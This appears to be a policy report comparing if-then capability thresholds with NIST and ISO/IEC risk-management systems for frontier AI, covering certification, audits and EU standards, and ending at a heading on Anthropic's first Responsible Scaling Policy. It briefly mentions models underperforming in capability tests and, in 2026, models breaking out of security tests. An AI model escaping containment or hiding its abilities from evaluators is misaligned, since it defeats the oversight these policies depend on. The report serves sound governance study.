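# If-then capability thresholds and management systems in frontier AI risk policy

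## Two ways to write a risk policy for frontier AI

In a frontier AI risk policy, a developer or government sets out how to handle severe risks from the most capable AI models. The first ones date from 2023 and draw on two structures. An if-then policy names a dangerous capability in advance and lists the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. A management-system policy leaves the list of dangers open and instead specifies who is responsible, how staff look for and judge risks, what records they keep and who checks the work. AI companies mostly began with the if-then form. The management-system form is older, and organisations in many industries already use it for quality, safety and information security.

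*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable AI whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. In practice, these are general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, with too many uses to list beforehand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance with a set of expert questions or a simulated cyberattack. A safeguard is a protective measure against harm from the model. Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, vetting users, and guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run.

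Risk depends only partly on a model's capabilities. A model that could help someone poison people poses little danger on a guarded server with no users, but more once anyone can use it. If-then policies focus on capabilities because developers can test for them before release, while management systems focus on risk, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure.

### The if-then rule

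Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and set out the usual definition in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The developer names a dangerous capability, promises to have particular safeguards ready for any model that has it, and accepts a delay to deployment or development if the safeguards are late. With C for the capability that testers measure, T for the threshold and M for the safeguards, the rule is:

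> If C ≥ T, require M before the next step. If M is not in place, hold.

The next step can be further training, use inside the company or public release.

Choosing the threshold T is the hardest part. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls this threshold a tripwire and proposes criteria for a good one. The capability should plausibly lead to very large damage, and it might appear fairly soon. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones now without a threshold. Fraud is a weak candidate on these criteria because banks would probably spend more on detection after the first incidents, and the losses might never reach catastrophic size.

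C is hard to measure. A model may do worse in a test than it would with better prompting, extra training or more tools, so the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out its full ability. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised similar tasks. For weapons, nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which volunteers would build and release one. Most evaluations in 2024 were therefore much easier than the real task. Poor results on biology questions were reassuring, because a model that did badly was unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Once models do well on such questions, the tests no longer provide that reassurance. Karnofsky proposes the "limit eval", the hardest feasible test, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon.

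He also recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required when tests suggest the capability is near. In the notation above, the condition becomes C ≥ T − b, where b is the safety margin. A larger b protects against weak elicitation and against improvements after the test, but it also puts burdensome restrictions on models that may be harmless.

If-then commitments have political appeal because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same one, which requires little more than testing until a model reaches the threshold. They also give companies a planning date for security and misuse protections that take years to build. Karnofsky acknowledges that these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that they depend on someone having anticipated the danger. He expects some safeguards,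 especially strong security for model weights, to help against unanticipated dangers too.

### The management loop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards that national bodies agree between them. In ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC (2023) define a management system as the connected elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. Applied to risk, it runs as a loop:

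> Set policy and roles → identify → analyse → evaluate → treat → monitor → audit → improve → begin again.

Top management states what the organisation intends and assigns responsibility to named people. It must also set the risk criteria, which the organisation will use to judge whether a risk is significant or acceptable. Staff then identify risks by looking for sources of harm, events that could trigger them and the likely consequences. Next, they analyse the risks by estimating how likely and how severe each harm is, given the existing controls. Model evaluations are one of several kinds of evidence used at this stage.

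Next, in risk evaluation, the organisation compares the analysed risk with its risk criteria. This step does not involve testing a model, although Ziosi and colleagues warned in 2025 that readers of company policies easily confuse the two. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it by removing the source, making the harm less likely or limiting the consequences. It must then compare the remaining risk, called residual risk, with the criteria again.

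These steps, from identifying to treating risks, make up the risk management process, which is part of a larger management system. Monitoring shows whether the controls still work in use. An audit is a systematic, independent check on whether the organisation meets its requirements. Management receives the audit findings, corrects the causes of failures and starts the next round. ISO (2023) sums up the method as Plan-Do-Check-Act.

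Because the loop begins with a search, it can find a danger that no one foresaw when the policy was drafted. The quality of the search depends on the people doing it, and existing guidance gives them limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that standards bodies developed most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before frontier AI arrived. The loop also has no fixed point at which every organisation must stop. Each organisation decides where to stop when it sets its own criteria, and it can make them lenient.

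### One model under both policies

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and its biologists suspect that the model could talk a novice through making a biological weapon.

Under an if-then policy, the company specifies a dangerous capability and the safeguards it requires before the model exists. In Karnofsky's worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person without expertise so well that the person would have a real chance of success. The safeguards must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice from the deployed model, and make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the weights. Evaluators test the model and report the results. Company leaders decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the safeguards fall short, the company holds the model back. In Karnofsky's version, a developer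 that cannot secure such a model should not even store it. The company breaches the policy if it goes ahead without the safeguards.

Under a management-system policy, the company records in advance its risk criteria, its assessment method and the person accountable for the result, but it need not mention biological weapons. A risk team later lists advice on making them among many other harms. It considers who might try, where a novice would still fail, and whether controls on ordering DNA would stop the attempt. It may count only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to what textbooks, search engines and older models already make possible. A manager then approves a risk treatment and accepts the residual risk. An auditor reads the file some months later.

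In a management system, a breach is what ISO/IEC call a nonconformity, meaning that a requirement was not met. For example, nobody did the assessment, or engineers never switched on a filter that a manager had approved. The developer must then take corrective action, which means removing the cause so that the failure does not recur. It does not have to withdraw the model from the market in the meantime.

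The same conduct can comply with one kind of policy and violate the other. A company might study the weapons risk carefully, record its reasons, find the risk acceptable under its own criteria and release the model with light filtering. It may then conform fully to its management system but break an if-then commitment. Another company might do everything its biological threshold requires but never examine whether the model could help sabotage a water plant. If its policy has no threshold for sabotage, the company has complied with it, but a competent auditor of its management system would find the risk identification incomplete.

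This example is no longer hypothetical. In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models probably fell short of the danger level. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without proof of the danger, which is how a buffer is meant to work. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which combine weight security with misuse prevention, are the kind of response that an if-then policy prepares for this situation.

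### Frameworks, guidelines and certifiable standards

Documents on the management side differ considerably in how binding they are, though discussions often group them together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It organises the work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which organisations of any size can adapt. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each user decides how much risk to bear. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed version 1.0 as under revision in 2026.

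ISO 31000 is a guideline on how to identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and monitor risks of any kind, in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 is designed for use alongside it, follows the same clause structure and adds advice on AI where needed (ISO/IEC, 2023). Organisations can compare their practice with these guidelines, but they cannot be certified to ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018).

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. The *ISO/IEC 42001* page from BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a certifiable framework, which means an outside body can certify that an organisation meets its requirements. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* entry covers the rules for certifiers, including when they should suspend or withdraw a certificate. Certification covers the organisation's arrangements for AI and does not evaluate any particular model. Organisations can choose their own risk process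 under the standard, so a company can run the ISO 31000 process inside a 42001 management system.

Even the word "risk" has different meanings in different documents. In ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 it means the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation, whereas in safety standards it means only possible harm. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the difference often causes confusion. It matters for frontier AI because a delayed product launch is a risk to a company's objectives under the broad definition, and a careless assessor could weigh it on the same scale as harm to the public.

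### Joining the rule to the loop

An if-then rule sets the conditions that must hold before a particular model goes further, while a management system sets out how an organisation finds its risks, who decides about them, and how anyone can later check that the work was done. Neither replaces the other, and if-then terms translate fairly well into the terms of risk management, with T as a risk criterion, C as a result of risk analysis, and M as a treatment that the organisation chose in advance. Bengio and colleagues treat if-then commitments as one mitigation practice alongside access controls and staged release. Ziosi and colleagues argued in 2025 for combining the rigour of the standards with the concrete thresholds of company policies.

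The translation is incomplete because a capability level does not establish how likely or severe the harm would be. Someone has to argue that a model at T would create an unacceptable risk, given its users, its safeguards and society's defences. A management process is a good place to make and revisit that argument.

The two structures also differ in how they treat revision. ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement, so an organisation that changes its criteria after a review may be following the standard correctly. An if-then commitment is effective because it stays fixed even when it becomes inconvenient. If a company raises T shortly before its next model would reach it, the company can call the change an improvement, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is one.

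The cases below cover both structures and several attempts to join them. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are prominent management-side documents for AI, and neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in use from 2023 to 2025, is an early and detailed if-then policy with a record of use. The British government's 2023 guidance and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit show why governments began with thresholds. Comparing company frameworks with risk-management standards shows what each leaves out. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI combines the two structures and uses "systemic risk tiers" as its acceptance criteria. Both structures came under strain in 2026, when companies rewrote their policies and models broke out of security tests, so that measuring a capability became a source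 of harm.

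## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, held three workshops, took public comments on two drafts and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT eight weeks earlier, so most of the drafting predates the public's use of general-purpose chatbots. The framework is meant for "AI actors", meaning anyone who designs, builds, tests, buys, deploys or operates an AI system, from a hospital buying diagnostic software to a company training a frontier model. Use is voluntary, and users can adopt only the parts that suit them.

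The working part of the framework, called the Core, consists of 72 statements, or subcategories, grouped into 19 categories under four functions. Each subcategory describes a result that the organisation should reach, but does not specify how to reach it or what evidence would show that it has been reached. NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps. A separate online Playbook suggests tactics, which are voluntary, like the framework itself.

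### Govern, Map, Measure, Manage

The Govern function covers the whole organisation. Under Govern 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A company could meet this with a board resolution naming the executive who approves each release, plus a file of the approvals. Under Govern 1.7, the organisation has a safe way to retire systems. This could be a procedure covering who can order a shutdown, what happens to customers who depend on the model, and where the weights go afterwards.

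The Map function covers one system and its setting. Staff write down the system's purposes, its expected users and the laws that apply (Map 1.1). They estimate how likely and how large each impact would be, using incident reports, experience with similar systems and feedback from outsiders (Map 5.1). Most organisations would record this in a risk register, a table of possible harms and their estimates. Under Map 1.5, which is a single line, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. Later subcategories that refer to a limit depend on these documented tolerances.

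Measure is the longest function, with 22 subcategories. Under Measure 1.1, staff choose metrics for the most significant risks first and record any risks that they will not or cannot measure, which together form a test plan. Measure 2.6 requires them to demonstrate that the system is safe, can fail safely and has a residual risk within the tolerance, which they would naturally do in a safety report. Measure 1.3 calls for reviewers who did not build the system, but they can be colleagues from another team.

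In Manage, the organisation acts on the results. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether development or deployment should proceed, which in practice means a signed release decision. Manage 1.3 allows it to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept high-priority risks. Manage 2.4 requires it to have working mechanisms for switching off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and to assign people to use them. A company could show this with an emergency procedure and the record of a drill.

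### A frontier model's two decision points

In the earlier example, developers suspect that their model could coach a novice in making a biological weapon. Before training, the company has its Govern documents in place and one executive owns the release decision. The Map step is harder for this company than for the hospital because it starts from the context of use, and a general-purpose model has thousands of contexts, most of which its customers will invent. NIST acknowledges that developers often will not know how others may use their systems. The Map team lists the uses it can, including chat, coding, laboratory help and misuse by someone who wants to grow a pathogen. It also records a risk tolerance, for example that the model must not materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack.

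NIST expects a user who has completed Map to know enough to make an initial go or no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. A frontier developer has to make this decision before the model exists, using forecasts and the record of earlier models. Saying no is cheapest at this point because the company has not yet paid for the training run.

Suppose the company goes ahead. After training, the Measure team runs biology tests, compares how novices perform harmless laboratory work with and without the model, and asks specialists to try to get past the filters. The team finds that the model helps novices somewhat and that the filters stop most attempts but not all.

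The executive makes the second decision at Manage 1.1 and can order stronger filters, limit detailed biology answers to vetted users, cancel the release, or accept the risk. If the company releases the model, staff monitor its use and handle incidents under Manage 4.1, and return to Map when its capabilities or uses change. Any of these choices, including release with light filters, can be consistent with the framework if the company documents that the residual risk is within its tolerance.

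### Self-set tolerance and the stop clause

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Laws and industry norms can influence it, organisations with different priorities and resources may set it differently, and it will probably change over time. NIST says an organisation should follow its sector's existing rules on acceptable risk, and define a "reasonable" tolerance itself if there are no guidelines. Frontier developers largely lacked such guidelines in 2023, since no sector had an established limit on how much help a chatbot may give someone planning a poisoning. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not work in some settings until questions about risk tolerance are settled.

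In the framework, NIST writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, its development and use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risks under control. Its three examples are major damage that is about to happen, severe harm that people are already suffering, and catastrophic risks that are "present". The clause covers development as well as release, as Karnofsky's if-then commitments do, and it applies to dangers that nobody listed in advance. However, it appears in an introductory passage on setting priorities, and none of the Core's 72 subcategories repeats it. A company that works through the Core line by line will therefore have to decide whether to proceed, but will find no condition under which it must stop.

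Write R for the residual risk that the organisation estimates and τ for the tolerance it has set. The clause then amounts to:

> If R > τ, stop until R ≤ τ.

Under the framework, an organisation both estimates its own risk and sets the limit it will tolerate. Two companies with equally capable models might each estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that their model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people. If the first had set its limit for such an event at 1 in 100,000 and the second at 1 in 1,000, the first would have to stop and the second could release, though both had followed the framework. If the first company then raised its limit to 1 in 1,000, it could point out that NIST expected tolerances to change.

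Outsiders can check very little of this. An organisation can satisfy Map 1.5 by documenting its risk tolerance in an internal file. It also need not publish the judgements about attackers, safeguards and society's defences behind its estimate of R. An if-then commitment also relies on the company's own tests, but the threshold is public, and an outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat the measurement. Public pressure can enforce the stop clause more easily when severe harm is already occurring than when a catastrophic risk is "present", because victims and journalists can see the harm, but nobody can observe the risk in the same way.

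### What the profiles add

NIST expected users to adapt its general framework by writing profiles, which apply the four functions to a particular setting with its own requirements and risk tolerances. It prescribes no template for profiles but gives hiring and fair housing as examples. It also foresaw profiles for technologies used across many sectors, such as large language models. An organisation can write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to close the gaps.

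The most important profile so far is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, released on 26 July 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted more than 200 suggested actions across twelve categories of risk, ranging from confident false statements to help with chemical and biological weapons. Several actions under Govern 1.3 come close to an if-then policy. Under these actions, organisations should set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them when approving deployment. Before developing highly capable models, they should plan tests for weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities. They should also plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. The profile does not supply values for the thresholds or attach particular safeguards to particular capabilities.

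NIST's second attempt, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as AI 800-1, dealt only with deliberate misuse. The US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for advanced AI, wrote it, and NIST published a second draft in January 2025. "Dual-use" models are general models that could also help an attacker, for example to build weapons or break into computers. This guidance is voluntary too, and it lets developers decide how much misuse risk is too much.

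Comments on the two drafts took different views of thresholds. GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, welcomed the first draft but advised that a comparison based on risk estimates should not determine whether a developer deploys a model. That worry is reasonable, because any estimate of R would be rough. GovAI also asked NIST to specify which models count as dual-use foundation models, and when following the guidance matters most. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, put risk thresholds first among its five recommended changes. NIST does not seem to have published a final version by late 2026.

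The Berkeley profile goes furthest towards filling the gap. Anthony Barrett and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in November 2023 for developers of general-purpose AI and foundation models. At Map 1.5, where NIST asks only for a documented tolerance, they tell developers to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. At Manage 1.1, they tell developers to revisit the earlier findings before going ahead with a major stage of a large model. This gives developers something definite to test against at the two decision points. But developers still have to choose the thresholds themselves, and the profile is academic guidance with no official force.

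### Revision and state law

In 2023 NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has since marked version 1.0 as under revision. The instruction clearly affects Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, but the three deletions would not affect risk tolerance or the stop clause. By early December 2026 no revised text had appeared, so the 2023 version remained in use. NIST was also extending the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

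The framework's name is unsettled. Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?* that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. The next day, NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old title.

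State legislators gave the voluntary framework some legal weight, but Colorado has since repealed its provision. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required businesses that used AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care. They could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Industry objected to the burden, and xAI sued. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the risk management and impact assessment duties and instead requires notices, explanations and human review, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

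The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* still rewards compliance with AI risk frameworks. A defendant that finds a violation through its own internal review is not liable for it if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. A violation that cannot be cured otherwise carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. Because the Act refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change the standard for this defence by editing it. The Act's prohibitions mostly concern intentional wrongs, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, so the defence gives a frontier developer little reason to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

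### Breadth and vagueness

The framework covers far more than a capability threshold can. It has subcategories for privacy, unfair bias, unreliable output, security and environmental cost, and many people already experience harms of these kinds. Measure 3.3 calls for ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes, and Manage 4.3 calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors. A company whose only policy was a set of capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks could ignore all these complaints without violating it. Measure 3.1 also calls for regular tracking of unanticipated risks, and Manage 2.3 for a procedure to respond to them. A ten-person firm can apply the framework to a purchased chatbot, which has no capability dangerous enough to need a threshold.

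Critics call the framework vague because almost any conduct can be made to fit it. Many subcategories require only that staff examine something and document the result. Users may pick among them, so a developer could leave out Measure 2.6, which calls for comparing residual risk with risk tolerance, and still say that it uses the framework. This matters more when a statute relies on the text. A Texas court deciding whether a company "substantially complies" with more than 200 optional suggestions would have little to measure against. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes Colorado's 2026 law as simplifying compliance by removing vague standards and governance requirements.

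NIST deliberately wrote a general framework and left the detail to profiles. No single number could suit both a hiring tool and a frontier model, and any numbers set in January 2023 would have become outdated. This is a good defense of the framework for ordinary uses, because employment law or medical regulation often supplies the limits it leaves out. The defense is weaker for frontier AI, because the final NIST profile asks developers to choose their own thresholds, the misuse guidance remained a draft, and the Berkeley profile is not binding. There is also little evidence on whether following the framework reduces harm. NIST left evaluating its effectiveness, including how to measure any improvement in AI systems, to future work.

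A developer can still set a firm limit under the NIST framework, although the framework does not require one or the steps to enforce it. The developer could state under Map 1.5 that it will not release a model if novices using it complete a proxy laboratory task at twice the rate of novices without it, unless specified safeguards have passed an outside test. Staff would report the result under Measure 2.6, and the executive would hold the release under Manage 1.1 if the policy required it. This policy would be an if-then commitment within the NIST framework, and outsiders could check it if the company chose to publish the limit and the results.

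## ISO/IEC 42001 and certified AI management systems

A company can say that it follows the NIST framework, but NIST has no scheme to certify this. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an independent auditor can check. Its clause numbers and core wording match those of management-system standards that large companies already knew, such as those for quality and security. A company with a security certificate can therefore often extend its existing audits and record-keeping to AI.

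### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning and resources. Clause 4 requires the organisation to determine its role (developing, selling or using AI), the people its AI affects, which of their requirements it will address, and whether climate change is relevant. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers risk assessment, risk treatment and objectives, and clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents.

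Clause 8 is the "do" part, in which staff carry out the assessments and treatments they planned. They repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when there is a significant change, such as a new model. Clause 9 is the "check" part, in which the organisation measures its performance, audits itself and reports the results to management. Under clause 10, it corrects failures and improves the system.

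The most important choice for outsiders is the scope of the management system, which the organisation sets itself under clause 4.3. The organisation must document the scope but can limit it to one product or division, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. A developer could therefore certify the division that sells a chatbot and leave out the one that trains the model.

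### Risk assessment, impact assessment and controls

Clause 6 requires both an AI risk assessment and an AI system impact assessment. In the risk assessment, staff identify risks that could help or hinder the organisation's AI objectives. They judge the consequences for the organisation, individuals and society against the organisation's own risk criteria. The impact assessment covers only what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. Staff use its findings in the risk assessment.

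For the model that might coach a novice in making a biological weapon, the impact assessment would describe an attack and its victims, which makes it harder for a company to consider only the damage a pandemic would do to its reputation. The risk assessment would assign the attack a level and compare that level with the criteria.

The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares its choices with a reference list in Annex A. Ami Mohandas, writing for Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 controls there under nine objectives, including controls on data quality, staff reporting of concerns, event logs and relations with suppliers. The organisation can leave out Annex A controls and add its own. It writes a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

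A developer could include an if-then commitment under two of the Annex A controls. One requires the organisation to define how it will test a system and against what criteria. The other requires a deployment plan and a check that the system meets the organisation's requirements before release. If the developer wrote a biological capability threshold into both, the auditor would check whether staff had applied it. However, the developer can also conform with only speed and accuracy targets.

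### How a company gets and keeps a certificate

The company hires a certification body, which a national accreditation body normally supervises. Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which splits the initial audit into two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. They then check whether staff do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick several recent releases, ask for the impact assessment of each, and interview the person who approved it.

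The auditor does not have to test a model's knowledge of virology. The audit also relies on samples. The certifier EY CertifyPoint states on Google's certificate for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, that it offers no "form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because of the limits of sampling.

If auditors find a major nonconformity, one that casts doubt on whether the management system works, the company must correct it before certification. For a minor one, an acceptable correction plan is enough. People who did not conduct the audit make the final certification decision. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a fuller renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page.

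In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for organisations that certify AI management systems. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if the audits are called something else. Each audit team must collectively understand AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry. Certifiers calculate the length of an audit from the number of people who work on the client's AI systems, then adjust it. They must also carry insurance in proportion to the client's turnover.

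### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Schellman, a certification body accredited in the United States by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. On the usual cycle, it would be due for renewal around the start of 2028.

Anthropic describes the certificate's scope in its announcement as "our AI management system" and names no product or model. It also lists the certificate among its credentials on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the developer API. Anthropic doesn't specify on either page whether the certificate covers unreleased models or its own use of them, where a dangerous capability would appear first.

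The certificate also includes no assessment of Claude itself. Anthropic described the certification as building on its existing if-then policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor could treat that policy as a company procedure and check whether staff followed it, but the certificate would still not establish that Anthropic had set its thresholds correctly or that a given model was below them. Similarly, A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, a business software company, names the company's AI products in its scope, but its small print says the certificate "shall in no way imply" that any product, process or service is certified.

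Several other companies that develop advanced models report certification on their own pages:

- Google: Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, announced the certificate on 18 December 2024. Google's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- OpenAI: OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page displays a certification badge and gives the scope as its consumer and business AI products and models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product table of audits, has no column for the standard.
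- Microsoft: Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has also announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- Amazon: Its cloud division, AWS, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. The first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.

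Most of these scopes list services that customers buy. That is useful to a bank choosing a supplier, but it gives the public little information about what happens in a developer's research division.

### Clean audits and dangerous models

Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that an independent auditor recertified Microsoft 365 Copilot with no nonconformities and no suggestions for improvement. Since the first certificate, in March 2025, Microsoft had made OpenAI's GPT-5 Copilot's default model and offered Anthropic's Claude as an option.

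OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) had classed the reasoning version as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards under the company's if-then policy. Microsoft's ISO/IEC 42001 auditor had no equivalent level to apply, but could check that Microsoft reviewed outside model suppliers for security and privacy and that senior staff oversaw the higher-impact systems. Both procedures are sensible, and OpenAI's safeguards may well have made the model acceptable to use. But Microsoft could get a clean result under the standard without anyone comparing the model's biological capability with a fixed limit.

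An auditor who does find a fault may leave the danger untouched as well. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a signed impact assessment before each release, and an auditor samples five releases. The following finding is invented:

> In one of the five files, the manager signed the impact assessment nine days after the model's release. This is a minor nonconformity because the company's procedure requires a signature before release.

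In this invented case, the assessment records that the model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. It rates the risk as "medium", and the company's criteria allow a vice-president to accept medium risks. The company changes its release software so that engineers cannot launch a model without a signature. The auditor confirms that the change works and closes the finding.

The company now conforms fully, but the model helps novices as much as it did before. The auditor could have objected if the company had lacked risk criteria or ignored them, but not because the criteria were lenient.

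### Evidence from other fields

Certification could still reduce harm if regular assessments and audits lead staff to fix problems they would otherwise miss. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a record, but researchers have studied older management-system standards for years.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities, some of which had joined ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They modelled the decision to join alongside later behaviour, because facilities that join may differ from the rest. They found that joining improved compliance with government environmental regulations.

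The safety results for ISO 9001 are more mixed. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared adopters in California with similar non-adopters, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and the sales and employment of those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall. Large safety gains would have been surprising, because ISO 9001 concerns the quality of products and services.

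OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of the workplace health and safety standard ISO 45001, was aimed directly at safety and did better. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certifiers' records to US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that certification reduced the number of injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent, and that workplaces that were already safer were more likely to seek certification.

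That selection effect complicates all such research. Companies choose whether to apply, and well-run companies find it easier to pass, so in a simple comparison, good management that was already there looks like an effect of the certificate. Matching similar companies and following them over time removes part of the problem, but it cannot rule out, for example, that a new director who cared about safety brought in both the certificate and the improvements. Assigning certification at random would settle the question, but these studies had to use companies that had chosen for themselves whether to apply.

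The studies give some reason to expect that a certified AI developer will handle frequent, visible problems better, such as privacy complaints or faulty outputs. They provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes. Researchers can measure workplace safety by counting injuries, but an AI developer could go years without a mass-casualty incident and still be running an unacceptable risk. The ISO 14001 result also depends on government rules. Regulators had already decided what counted as a violation, and the management system helped facilities comply. A frontier developer that sets its own risk criteria has no such external limit unless a law or a binding commitment sets one.

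### Why the EU has a separate standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to have a quality management system. European standards bodies do not consider ISO/IEC 42001 sufficient to meet this requirement. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. The standards bodies left it out of the harmonisation process, through which a standard gains legal weight, and drafted EN 18286 instead.

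ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives. But the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) explains, regulates AI systems through the EU's product safety rules, which require a provider to show that a particular system meets legal requirements. The Act also treats risk only as possible harm, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word more broadly.

EN 18286 therefore covers the provider's legal duties in more detail. According to SGS's *EN 18286* (2026), it emphasizes technical documentation, testing, validation and monitoring after a product goes on sale. Smith notes that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act's obligations, so a provider cannot replace them with its own objectives. Annexes in the draft map its structure to ISO/IEC 42001, which lets certified companies reuse some of their work.

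CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the EU AI Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Authorities now presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

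ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in March 2026, according to Standards.ie's entry for *EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), but that adoption does not carry the same legal presumption. EN 18286 is of limited use for the biological weapons example. BSI says it focuses on quality management for high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on a system's intended use. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which the EU code of practice addresses.

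## Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

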